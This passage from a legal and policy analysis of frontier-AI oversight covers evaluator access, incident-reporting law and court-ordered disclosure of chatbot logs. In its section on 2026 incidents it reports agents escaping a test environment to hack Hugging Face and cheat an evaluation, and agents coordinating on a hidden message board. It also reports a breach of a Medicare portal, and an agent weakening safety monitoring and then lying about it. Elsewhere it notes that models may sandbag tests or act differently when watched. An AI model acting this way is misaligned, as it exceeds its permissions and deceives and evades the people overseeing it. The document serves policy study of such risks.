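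When a British House of Commons committee asked about the November redactions, Anthropic refused to supply the missing material. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the material was commercially very sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that the refusal "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The refusal is understandable, since publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing, but a confidential report to a regulator would avoid this problem.

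### OpenAI's assessors and the dismissed researchers

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors with narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company's own monitors missed. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

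*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that Apollo accepted. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the scheme and the choice of assessors, but thinks the scheme falls well short of Altman's promise.

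Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's outside assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

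The restrictions on conversation matter more because of a dispute a month earlier. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

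A court could not treat the case as proof that OpenAI punishes candour, because the facts are in dispute. It could still accept that employees who have seen colleagues dismissed may say less to an evaluator, even if the company had good grounds for the dismissals. The Code forbids retaliation against outside evaluators after release, and it lists the absence of retaliation against people who inform the authorities as a sign of a healthy company culture. An employee who confides in a private evaluator may fall outside both provisions.

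### Whether voluntary access is enough

Voluntary testing by governments is even less settled. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to the British AI Security Institute. In the United States, an executive order relies on developers offering their models for government testing before release, and Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about whether they will see enough benefit to take part. The administration has not published the testing framework. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a watchdog group is suing for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The Commission can hardly let test results it never sees replace its own rules.

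| | Outside testing under the Code | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it happens | The Code, for every signatory without an exception | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What evaluators examine | The model before release, and again later | Internal research and risk reports | Training, internal tests and internal use |
| What the developer can withhold | Only what national security law requires, in its own report to the AI Office | Non-public information, in METR's published report | Confidential information, in published reports |

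The voluntary schemes have the important advantage of covering training and internal use, where the summer's incidents began. They can also last much longer than the Code's 20 business days. A developer with such a scheme could fairly object to paying for a second, shallower round before release, but it may not have to, since the same evaluators can do the work that the Code requires.

That flexibility also weakens the developer's case at the necessity stage. The duty adds little to what a willing company already does and mainly affects companies that are unwilling or change their minds. Two companies' schemes would not achieve the aim as well across the industry. The duty also gives the Commission a report that the developer cannot edit for commercial reasons. The General Court rejected a similar form of self-selection in Meta's case.

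The Code also leaves a gap, because evaluators' own reports go to the AI Office only as far as their confidentiality agreements allow. A developer could try to use a strict agreement to keep the most revealing evidence out of those reports. The developer must still include all relevant test results in its own report, and the Commission can demand more information under Article 91.

### Cost and delay

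Nobody has published a reliable price for outside evaluation, but OpenAI's scheme gives an idea of the effort. At an assumed €30,000 per person per month, Apollo's team of six would cost €720,000 for four months, before computing costs. A large developer could easily pay this, but a small one might have to cut its own safety staff.

Delay can cost far more than the evaluators' fee. If outside tests hold back a new model for four weeks, and that model would bring in €2 billion a year, the developer loses about €154 million in sales, over 200 times the fee. The developer may avoid this loss, because outsiders can often test a nearly finished model while the company runs its own tests. The Code also lets a developer acting in good faith submit its full report up to 15 business days late, if it sends an interim version at once.

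These costs can be compared with the harm that testing might prevent. If the potential damage is €1 billion, close to California's threshold for catastrophe, a four-week delay is worth its cost only if testing lowers the probability of that damage by more than 15 percentage points. If the damage is €100 billion, a reduction of about 0.15 points is enough. If testing causes no delay, the €720,000 fee is worth paying even in the €1 billion case, as long as testing lowers the probability by about 0.07 points.

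The comparison mixes different kinds of loss, since the company bears the delay and other people would bear most of the damage. It also depends on how good the tests are. An evaluation that catches one dangerous model in five prevents at most a third as much harm as one that catches three in five, for roughly the same price. EU judges would not require the legislature to make such a calculation, as Amazon's failed challenge to the Commission's cost estimates showed. A developer would do better to challenge a particular delay, for example if the Commission insisted on a further round of tests that repeated a recent one. The Code's rule against duplication would support that challenge.

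### Which models need outside testing

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned in July 2025 that this threshold might soon cover too many models. They had assumed the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures of capability, or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

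A computing threshold is practical because a developer can calculate a model's computing use before training starts, and officials can check the figure without testing anything. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because better methods let newer models do more with less of it. The threshold therefore covers models that have fallen well behind the leaders and may miss a smaller one that has caught up. A capability threshold would fit the aim better, but somebody has to test a model to learn its capabilities, and a model that deliberately underperforms on the tests could escape the duty.

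The exception for similarly safe models partly corrects this. A developer may skip outside testing if its model scores no higher than a safe reference model on up-to-date benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and it has no other reason to expect a materially greater risk. This limits the duty to models that may be riskier than the reference model, which should help the Commission defend it at the necessity stage. But the exception relies on light tests, which can miss abilities that a model hides.

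It also favours established companies. The developer must know the reference model thoroughly. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, but for other models only if the developer has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the weights. OpenAI can therefore compare a new model with its previous one, but a new company cannot compare its model with OpenAI's, even if its own is plainly weaker. It would need a well-documented model with public weights instead. A small provider could thus pay for outside tests that a much larger rival avoids for an equally capable model. The small provider would have a good argument that the Commission should accept public evidence that its model is behind the leaders, because that would burden it less without putting anyone at greater risk.

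## Compulsory incident reporting

Outside evaluators look for dangers before a model harms anyone. When they miss one, the authorities usually depend on the developer to tell them what happened. The AI Act and the laws of California and New York require developers to report such incidents, but they differ on which events count and how soon the report is due.

### Definitions and deadlines

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets a specific deadline for each kind of harm, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The Code also includes serious cybersecurity breaches among reportable incidents, which the Act's definition does not mention.

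| Rule | What counts | Recipient | Deadline | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | None |
| Code of Practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | None |
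| SB 53 | Death or injury from tampered or stolen weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly anonymised report to lawmakers, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same as SB 53 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly anonymised report to lawmakers, from 2028 |

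California gives developers 15 days from the discovery of an incident to report it. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, they have 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed 15 days and a duty to report only definite incidents, but legislators won the stricter rule. According to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), California's SB 53 instead left out the 72-hour deadline of SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

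The state reports need only the date of the incident, a plain statement of what happened, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Code also asks for the chain of events, the developer's response and an analysis of the cause. The developer must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that.

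### The incidents of 2026

In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI disclosed the attack that month. In August, METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

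Another breach took much longer to come out. In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later it described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so, ABC News reported.

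California told reporters that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four incident categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth, deception of the developer, might cover the agent that lied about the monitoring, but it is hard to apply to an attack on another company. New York copied the definition, so its law would probably not have covered the attack either. Under the Code, the attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days.

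### Whether reports lead to learning

Proportionality review does not apply to the American laws, but they are examples of a milder version of the European duty. The European duty is meant to let authorities respond quickly and learn from what went wrong. The first aim depends mainly on how soon developers report an incident, and the second on how much detail they provide.

The best measured evidence on learning from disclosure comes from breaches of personal data. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states between 2002 and 2009, as more of them began requiring companies to tell customers about breaches. The laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. Part of this modest effect may come from customers protecting themselves, which they cannot do if only an authority receives the report.

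Laube and Böhme (2016), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, modelled a duty closer to those on AI developers. They predict that lawmakers will struggle to set a penalty at which the duty does more good than harm, even if reports are useful, because an auditor who finds an unreported breach cannot tell whether the company hid it or never noticed it. This result is theoretical. AI makes the problem worse, because an agent that evades its monitors can leave an honest developer unaware of an incident.

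The European duty would still pass the undemanding suitability stage, but a duty as narrow as California's would come closer to failing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy and urges California to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The state's first yearly report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the Hugging Face attack did not count, that report may contain very little.

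### Whether voluntary reporting is enough

A developer would first argue that companies already disclose incidents without compulsion. OpenAI's record only partly supports this. OpenAI quickly disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face could have made it public itself, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. It took about three months to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, and the government apparently knew nothing about it until September. Most of the 19 published cases were also several months old. Reporting within five days would have been a large improvement, although a report under the Code would have gone to Brussels, not Canberra.

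A court also cannot infer from OpenAI's publications how other developers behave. A company that has published no incidents may have had none, missed them or kept them quiet. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, but in August it asked California for stronger rules that would require monitoring of models during development for events such as break-ins. Monitoring would address the ignorance of incidents that worries Laube and Böhme, but it would cost much more than reporting. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, a chief executive who doubts that smaller competitors could absorb the cost.

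### How wide the definition should be

A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that its wider definition has no basis in law. Article 55 covers serious incidents as the Act defines them, and copying test answers from another company's server is not obviously "serious harm to property". The Commission could reply that an intrusion violates EU data protection law if it exposes personal data, and that this law protects a fundamental right. That reply would work for a health insurance portal if the agent reached patients' records, but it would be weaker if the agents took only test material.

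Wide definitions can also overload an authority with trivial reports. When the GDPR took effect in 2018, Britain's data protection authority received about 500 calls a week on its breach line, and its deputy commissioner said that roughly a third concerned breaches too minor to report. Companies must currently report every data breach to the authority unless it is unlikely to create any risk. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU proposed requiring reports only of breaches that probably create a high risk for the people affected, and extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

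The AI Office is much less likely than data protection authorities to be overwhelmed by reports, because only a few dozen companies build models with systemic risk, while data protection rules cover millions of organisations. This weakens the argument a developer could make from the Council's position that a narrower duty is enough. The cost to each developer is also small. If each of OpenAI's 19 cases had taken an employee a week to write up, the total cost would be about €130,000 at €30,000 a month. Judges who accepted Amazon's far heavier duties would not strike down the reporting duty over that sum.

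A definition of incidents based on what the model did, and not only on how much harm followed, seems easier to defend at the necessity stage. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches did limited damage, but they showed that agents could leave their intended environment. An authority that hears only about disasters learns about this too late. The Act's requirement of actual harm makes the duty lighter but less able to serve its main purpose, and the Code's extra category corrects this only for cybersecurity.

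### Merging duplicate reports

One break-in could require several reports. If an AI agent exposed patients' data in an EU country, the developer might have to tell the AI Office within five days and the data protection authority within 72 hours. If the developer is subject to NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, it would also have to send the national cybersecurity authority a first warning within 24 hours. Each report uses different legal terms, and inconsistencies between the reports could later count against the developer.

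The European Commission proposed a single EU entry point for cyber and data incident reports. The Council prefers one entry point in each country, with an EU-level information point and rules for cross-border cases, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Neither version is law, and Cornelißen expects that the European Parliament will not settle its position until February 2027. National entry points would help AI developers less than a single EU one, since their reports go to the AI Office in Brussels.

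To avoid duplicate reporting, both American states may designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as their own. A developer that follows it then satisfies the state's duty, though New York still requires a copy of each federal report. This is a milder means that works equally well, provided the authority receives the same facts at the same time. A European developer could reasonably ask for the same arrangement, but a court would more likely treat duplicate reporting as a minor burden than annul the duty because of it.

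### Secrecy and leaks

None of the rules makes individual reports public, which removes the developer's strongest objection. The Court of Justice has accepted even stricter secrecy in aviation. In *RTL Nederland* (2024), a Dutch broadcaster requested reports its government held on the safety of Ukrainian airspace before flight MH17 was shot down in 2014. The Court held that EU law keeps such reports confidential even from the press, and that this limit on freedom of expression was proportionate because people would report less if their reports could become public. The AI Office could rely on this reasoning to refuse requests for incident reports.

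A leaked incident report could do great harm, because a good report explains how a model got past its controls and a thief could use it to repeat the attack. California and New York must restrict access to reports about internal use to authorised staff, but that requirement does not expressly cover other incident reports. A developer could ask for the restriction to cover all incident reports, and for permission to send the most dangerous technical details separately.

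### Using a report against the developer

The hardest question at the balancing stage is whether an authority may use a report to punish the company that wrote it. California's attorney general may pass reports to other agencies, and the Counsel Stack text of the reporting section contains no limit on using them against the developer. New York's office must consider sending reports to the state's attorney general, who can sue for penalties. The AI Act has no such limit either, and the AI Office both receives the reports and investigates breaches. The *Orkem* privilege stops the Commission from demanding a confession, but a factual account of a break-in may damage the developer almost as much.

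Whether this discourages reporting depends on what the developer expects to lose. Let *F* be the fine or damages that an honest report would lead to, *G* the extra penalty for not reporting, and *q* the chance that the authority finds out anyway. Reporting costs the developer *F*, while hiding the incident costs it *q* × (*F* + *G*) on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if

q > F / (F + G)

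According to Crowell & Moring, California can recover at most $1 million for a failure to report, and only from large developers. If a report would expose a company to $10 million in liability, reporting costs less on average than staying silent only when the chance of discovery is above about 91%. In the EU, the penalty for silence can be as large as the fine for the underlying breach, in which case reporting costs less once that chance exceeds 50%. These figures exaggerate the temptation to stay silent, because companies also care about their reputation and the law, but they show how weak California's penalty is.

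Under a limited-use rule, the authority could punish the developer only with evidence it would have found without the report. Reporting would then cost *q* × *F* on average, which is always less than the *q* × (*F* + *G*) cost of hiding. But the rule must also cover evidence that investigators find by following up the report. In the California example, with a 50% chance of discovery, hiding costs $5.5 million on average. If a report raised the chance of a successful case from 50% to 60%, reporting would cost $6 million, and the company would again do better to stay silent. German data protection law bars fines based on a company's own breach report unless the company consents, but it may not cover this follow-up evidence.

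Aviation shows how strongly such protection can affect reporting. In 2001 Denmark required air traffic controllers to report incidents but promised them confidentiality and protection from punishment. The number of reports rose from 15 in the previous year to 980 in the first year (Nørbjerg 2003, *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*). These figures measure reporting, not safety, and the reporters were individuals who feared for their jobs. A company with lawyers may respond less dramatically, but it also has reason to fear punishment for what it reports.

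A reckless developer could also abuse this protection by reporting an incident to make the evidence unusable. EU aviation law deals with this by denying protection in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. An AI rule could do the same, and could protect only the report and what investigators derive from it, so that logs they obtain independently could still be used as evidence. Victims should keep their right to sue.

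Voluntary disclosure would need protection too. A rule that protected only compulsory reports would not cover a developer that disclosed an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which California did not require OpenAI to report. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The suit may be justified, and nothing suggests that OpenAI would have avoided it by disclosing less.

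At the necessity stage, a developer could argue that a limited-use rule is a milder alternative. If the Commission defends the duty as a way to learn from incidents, it would find it hard to reply that this alternative works less well, because protected developers would probably report more. If the Commission also wants the reports as evidence for fines, it has to name enforcement as an aim and justify the heavier interference. On Alexy's scale, a confidential report that nobody can use against its author is a light interference (1), while one that can support a fine of 3% of turnover is arguably serious (4). If the danger is serious but the evidence for it is only plausible, the duty scores 2 with the limited-use rule and 1/2 without it.

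The EU courts would probably not strike down the duty for lacking such a rule, because they could exclude a report when they review a particular fine. But that would come too late to influence a developer deciding, within five days, how much to write. Lawmakers could settle the matter earlier by having a body other than the enforcer receive the reports. American pilots send their incident reports to NASA, which removes the names before the aviation regulator sees them, and the regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. With only a few dozen AI developers, removing names would rarely hide who wrote a report, so the separate body would also need the power to refuse requests from investigators.

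## When oversight exposes users' conversations

The secrecy rules for incident reports mainly protect the developer, but a report may also quote what a user typed into a chatbot. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts, marriages and immigration status. A duty to disclose or give access to those conversations interferes with the users' rights as well as the developer's, and courts protect the users' rights more strongly.

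The EU judgments on phone records apply at least as strongly to chat logs, because these contain users' actual words. The 2002 directive on electronic communications was written for services that carry messages between people, so it may not cover chatbots. Such a gap would not help a government much, because the Court of Justice relied on the Charter alone when it struck down the data retention directive. General access to the content of chats would also threaten the essence of the right to private life.

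### Chats in model tests and incident reports

Some of a developer's employees can presumably read customers' conversations, so inspectors with employee-level access under the Commission's regulation could too. They seldom need to, because they can find out what a model can do by running their own prompts on a separate copy that serves no customers. A demand for real conversations for that purpose would fail at the necessity stage.

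Other questions are harder to answer without real conversations, such as whether the developer's monitoring catches misuse, or whether a model behaves differently when it does not detect that it is being tested. Letting the developer search its own logs and report the totals would involve the kind of self-selection that the General Court rejected when Meta proposed it. It would be fairer for the inspectors to choose a random sample, the developer to remove identifying details, and the inspectors to read the sample on the developer's premises. A court or independent body should approve the inspection first, since the users cannot challenge it.

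An incident report usually involves far fewer people. If someone persuaded a model to help with a poison, the authority needs to know how they did it, but not who they were. The developer can quote the prompts that worked, leave out the rest of the conversation and replace the user's name with a code. Even a short extract can be very sensitive, for example if the user was thinking of suicide, and in such cases a summary will often do. California and New York require only a plain statement of what happened, so a developer can comply without quoting anyone. An authority that wants the user's name has begun investigating a person, and should have to meet the conditions that apply to the police.

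### The order to keep deleted chats

The best-documented dispute over access to chats in bulk comes from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers and authors followed. According to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026), the publishers say the companies built their AI with millions of news articles and now compete unfairly with the newspapers that wrote them. The publishers wanted the logs to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work.

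In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who supervises the exchange of evidence in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, refused to make OpenAI keep every chat. But in May she ordered the company to preserve and set aside all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025).

Wang worried that the deleted chats might differ from the rest. A user who had found a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence. OpenAI replied that it already kept tens of billions of conversations and that the order was disproportionate. Three days after the order, Wang said the question of proportionality "remains open", but left the order in force. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected OpenAI's objection. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails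 To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

The inference is reasonable, but it concerns a few users, while the order covered everyone whose chats OpenAI would have deleted. The Court of Justice rejected that kind of extension from a few people to everyone in *Tele2*. The New York order was narrower in some ways, since it applied to one company, a judge supervised it, and the chats stayed with OpenAI. But it was also harsher, because it covered content that users had specifically asked OpenAI to erase.

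A proposed order from June 2025 in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft* (2025) offered a milder method. The parties would have compared two samples of chats, and the preservation duty would have been lifted if they found no material difference. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025) reports that the duty to set aside new chats ended that autumn, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

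According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the first large sample of chats handed over ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded deleted chats. The chats kept for months despite millions of people's deletion requests therefore added nothing to the sample.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025 the two sides disagreed about what the offer meant. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the chats related to the plaintiffs' works, while the publishers wanted the whole sample.

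OpenAI (2025) set out its alternative in an objection to Stein. Search terms and text matching would find chats that contained passages from the plaintiffs' articles. For everything else, software would sort the chats by topic, and the plaintiffs would see only the categories. The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200 chats, were relevant to their claims.

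OpenAI also explained that its software removed names, contact details and numbers, but was not designed to remove private facts that do not directly identify anyone, such as an account of someone's finances. Such facts can still reveal who a person is. After AOL released the searches of 650,000 anonymised users in 2006, two Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI added that Wang had protected the Times's own chat logs from disclosure because they contained the same kind of private material.

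Wang had ordered the full handover in November 2025 and confirmed it in December. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe these conversations as recently discovered. Together the two orders cover 108 million chats, more than five times the sample OpenAI had offered.

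### The proportionality factors in Rule 26

In American civil lawsuits, Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one side demand evidence from the other only if it is relevant and "proportional to the needs of the case". Advocate Magazine's *Proportionality and necessity under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)* quotes the six factors that judges must consider. OpenAI's objection did not contest the first four, and the judges' reasoning depended on the last two.

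| Factor | How it bears on the ChatGPT logs |
|---|---|
| Importance of the issues | Favours the plaintiffs: the case may help decide whether developers can train on copyrighted work without permission |
| Amount in controversy | Favours the plaintiffs: billions of dollars may be at stake |
| Each side's access to the information | Favours the plaintiffs: only OpenAI has the logs |
| Each side's resources | Favours the plaintiffs: OpenAI can afford the work |
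| Importance of the evidence | Wang: copied passages support the plaintiffs' claims, and other chats bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying |
| Burden against likely benefit | Wang: the burden on OpenAI and its users is minimal |

Privacy is not one of the listed factors, so the judges counted it as part of the burden. They accepted that users' privacy interests were "sincere" but found three safeguards sufficient: the number of chats was cut from tens of billions to 20 million, identifying details were removed, and a protective order limited who could see the material.

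OpenAI relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which a federal appeals court stopped the handover of thousands of wiretapped calls because the trial judge had not limited it to relevant calls. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) reports that Stein distinguished the case because, in his view, users had "voluntarily disclosed" their chats to OpenAI and so had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had secretly recorded.

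Stein also rejected the argument that Wang had to choose the least burdensome method or explain why she rejected OpenAI's. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that he found OpenAI had cited no authority for such a duty. Under Rule 26, courts thus weigh everything together, with no separate necessity stage. Stein's own review was also limited, since a district judge overturns this kind of order only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law.

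In Europe the argument about voluntary disclosure would carry little weight. The Court of Justice has never treated phone customers' willingness to give their data to the company as consent to the state's use of it. The Court has also applied data protection law to evidence in civil cases. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a dispute between a Swedish builder and its client over hours worked, it held that a judge asked to order disclosure of a staff register must weigh the interests of the people named in it and consider less intrusive measures, such as replacing their names with pseudonyms.

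A European judge would therefore have had to address OpenAI's alternative, but might still have rejected it. Text matching finds copied passages but can miss close paraphrases, and the plaintiffs would have depended on OpenAI's tools to find evidence against OpenAI. In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that the company had misled them about its ability to search its data. Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports their claim that OpenAI had already collected about 78 million anonymised chats before the Times sued. World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence* reported that OpenAI called the accusations "blatantly false". If the accusations are true, they undermine much of OpenAI's argument about the burden. An independent expert could have searched the sample for both sides, which would have addressed the plaintiffs' distrust without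 giving them every chat.

### Reporting dangerous users to the police

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the year before without telling the police, and after the attack some Canadian politicians called for a legal duty to report such users. The EU already has a similar duty in Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, which requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

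A duty limited to what the developer's staff have already found would probably satisfy the data retention judgments. It concerns a particular person, rests on evidence, and serves one of the most important aims of ordinary policing. The developer should send only the threatening messages and whatever identifies the user, and freeze the rest of the account until a court decides whether the police may read it. The police should tell the user once doing so can no longer harm the investigation, and delete the material if the suspicion proves unfounded.

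A duty to search every conversation for signs of danger would be much harder to defend, because it would subject everyone to analysis of what they write. In 2020 the Court of Justice allowed automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data only during a serious threat to national security, and chats reveal more than such data does.

Such a search would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom are planning serious violence, and software detects 90% of those 1,000 but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. These figures are invented, and the software is more accurate than anyone could safely assume. It would flag 900 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. If staff read all the flagged chats, they would see the private conversations of those 100,000 harmless people. If they then dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept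 90% of the true ones, the police would receive 810 justified reports and about 1,000 unjustified ones.

The line between the two duties is blurry because developers already scan chats for misuse voluntarily. If a law punishes a company for not reporting what it knows, the company has a reason to scan less. If the law also punishes it for not reporting what it should have known, the company has to scan everything, and the narrow duty becomes the broad one. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to scan less by penalising only deliberate concealment. Under either version, someone with violent thoughts may stop talking about them to any service that might call the police.

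### What it costs to protect users

Sampling is the least burdensome way to protect users' conversations when the goal is to measure how often something happens. The table uses the publishers' lower estimate, one relevant chat in 100,000. The margin of error is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of relevant chats.

| Chats handed over | Relevant chats expected | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
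| 1 million | 10 | ±63% |
| 20 million | 200 | ±14% |
| 120 million | 1,200 | ±6% |
| 1.4 billion | 14,000 | ±2% |

Exposing 120 million conversations instead of 20 million cuts the error from 14% to 6%. A regulator that wants to know whether a type of misuse is common or rare does not need that precision. But sampling is nearly useless for finding one particular event. If an authority sees one chat in 1,000, it has a 99.9% chance of missing the conversation in which someone planned an attack.

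De-identification software can remove too little, so that a reader can recognise the person, or too much, so that the text loses its value as evidence. In January 2026 Wang called OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and remove less (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*). Chats are harder to anonymise than phone records because the private information can be anywhere in the text.

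Testing a model with invented prompts doesn't expose users' conversations, but the prompts cover only what the testers thought of, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it does with customers. Testers can narrow the gap between tests and real use by having people who have seen a small, de-identified sample of real chats write prompts in the same style.

A developer can separate logs in two ways. It can keep customers' chats off the systems it opens to inspectors, which loses almost nothing provided the test copy runs like the real service. It can also store chat text apart from account details, which protects users if a file leaks but stops investigators from linking chats by the same person. Linking them may be the only way to spot someone who splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces. Storing the text separately also protects users less than separating IP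 addresses did in the French piracy case, because a chat's text alone can identify its author.

A developer could also keep less user data. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who argues that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data in the first place. Early deletion protects users from regulators, litigants and thieves, but it also destroys evidence of any incident discovered after the deletion date. A developer that deletes chats quickly therefore needs a rule for preserving relevant ones as soon as it suspects an incident.

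## How American courts test the same duties

The judges who ordered OpenAI to hand over millions of chats compared benefit and burden because a rule of civil procedure required it. American judges seldom make that comparison openly when a company argues that a statute violates the US Constitution. They first classify the right and the measure, and that classification determines how much the government has to prove.

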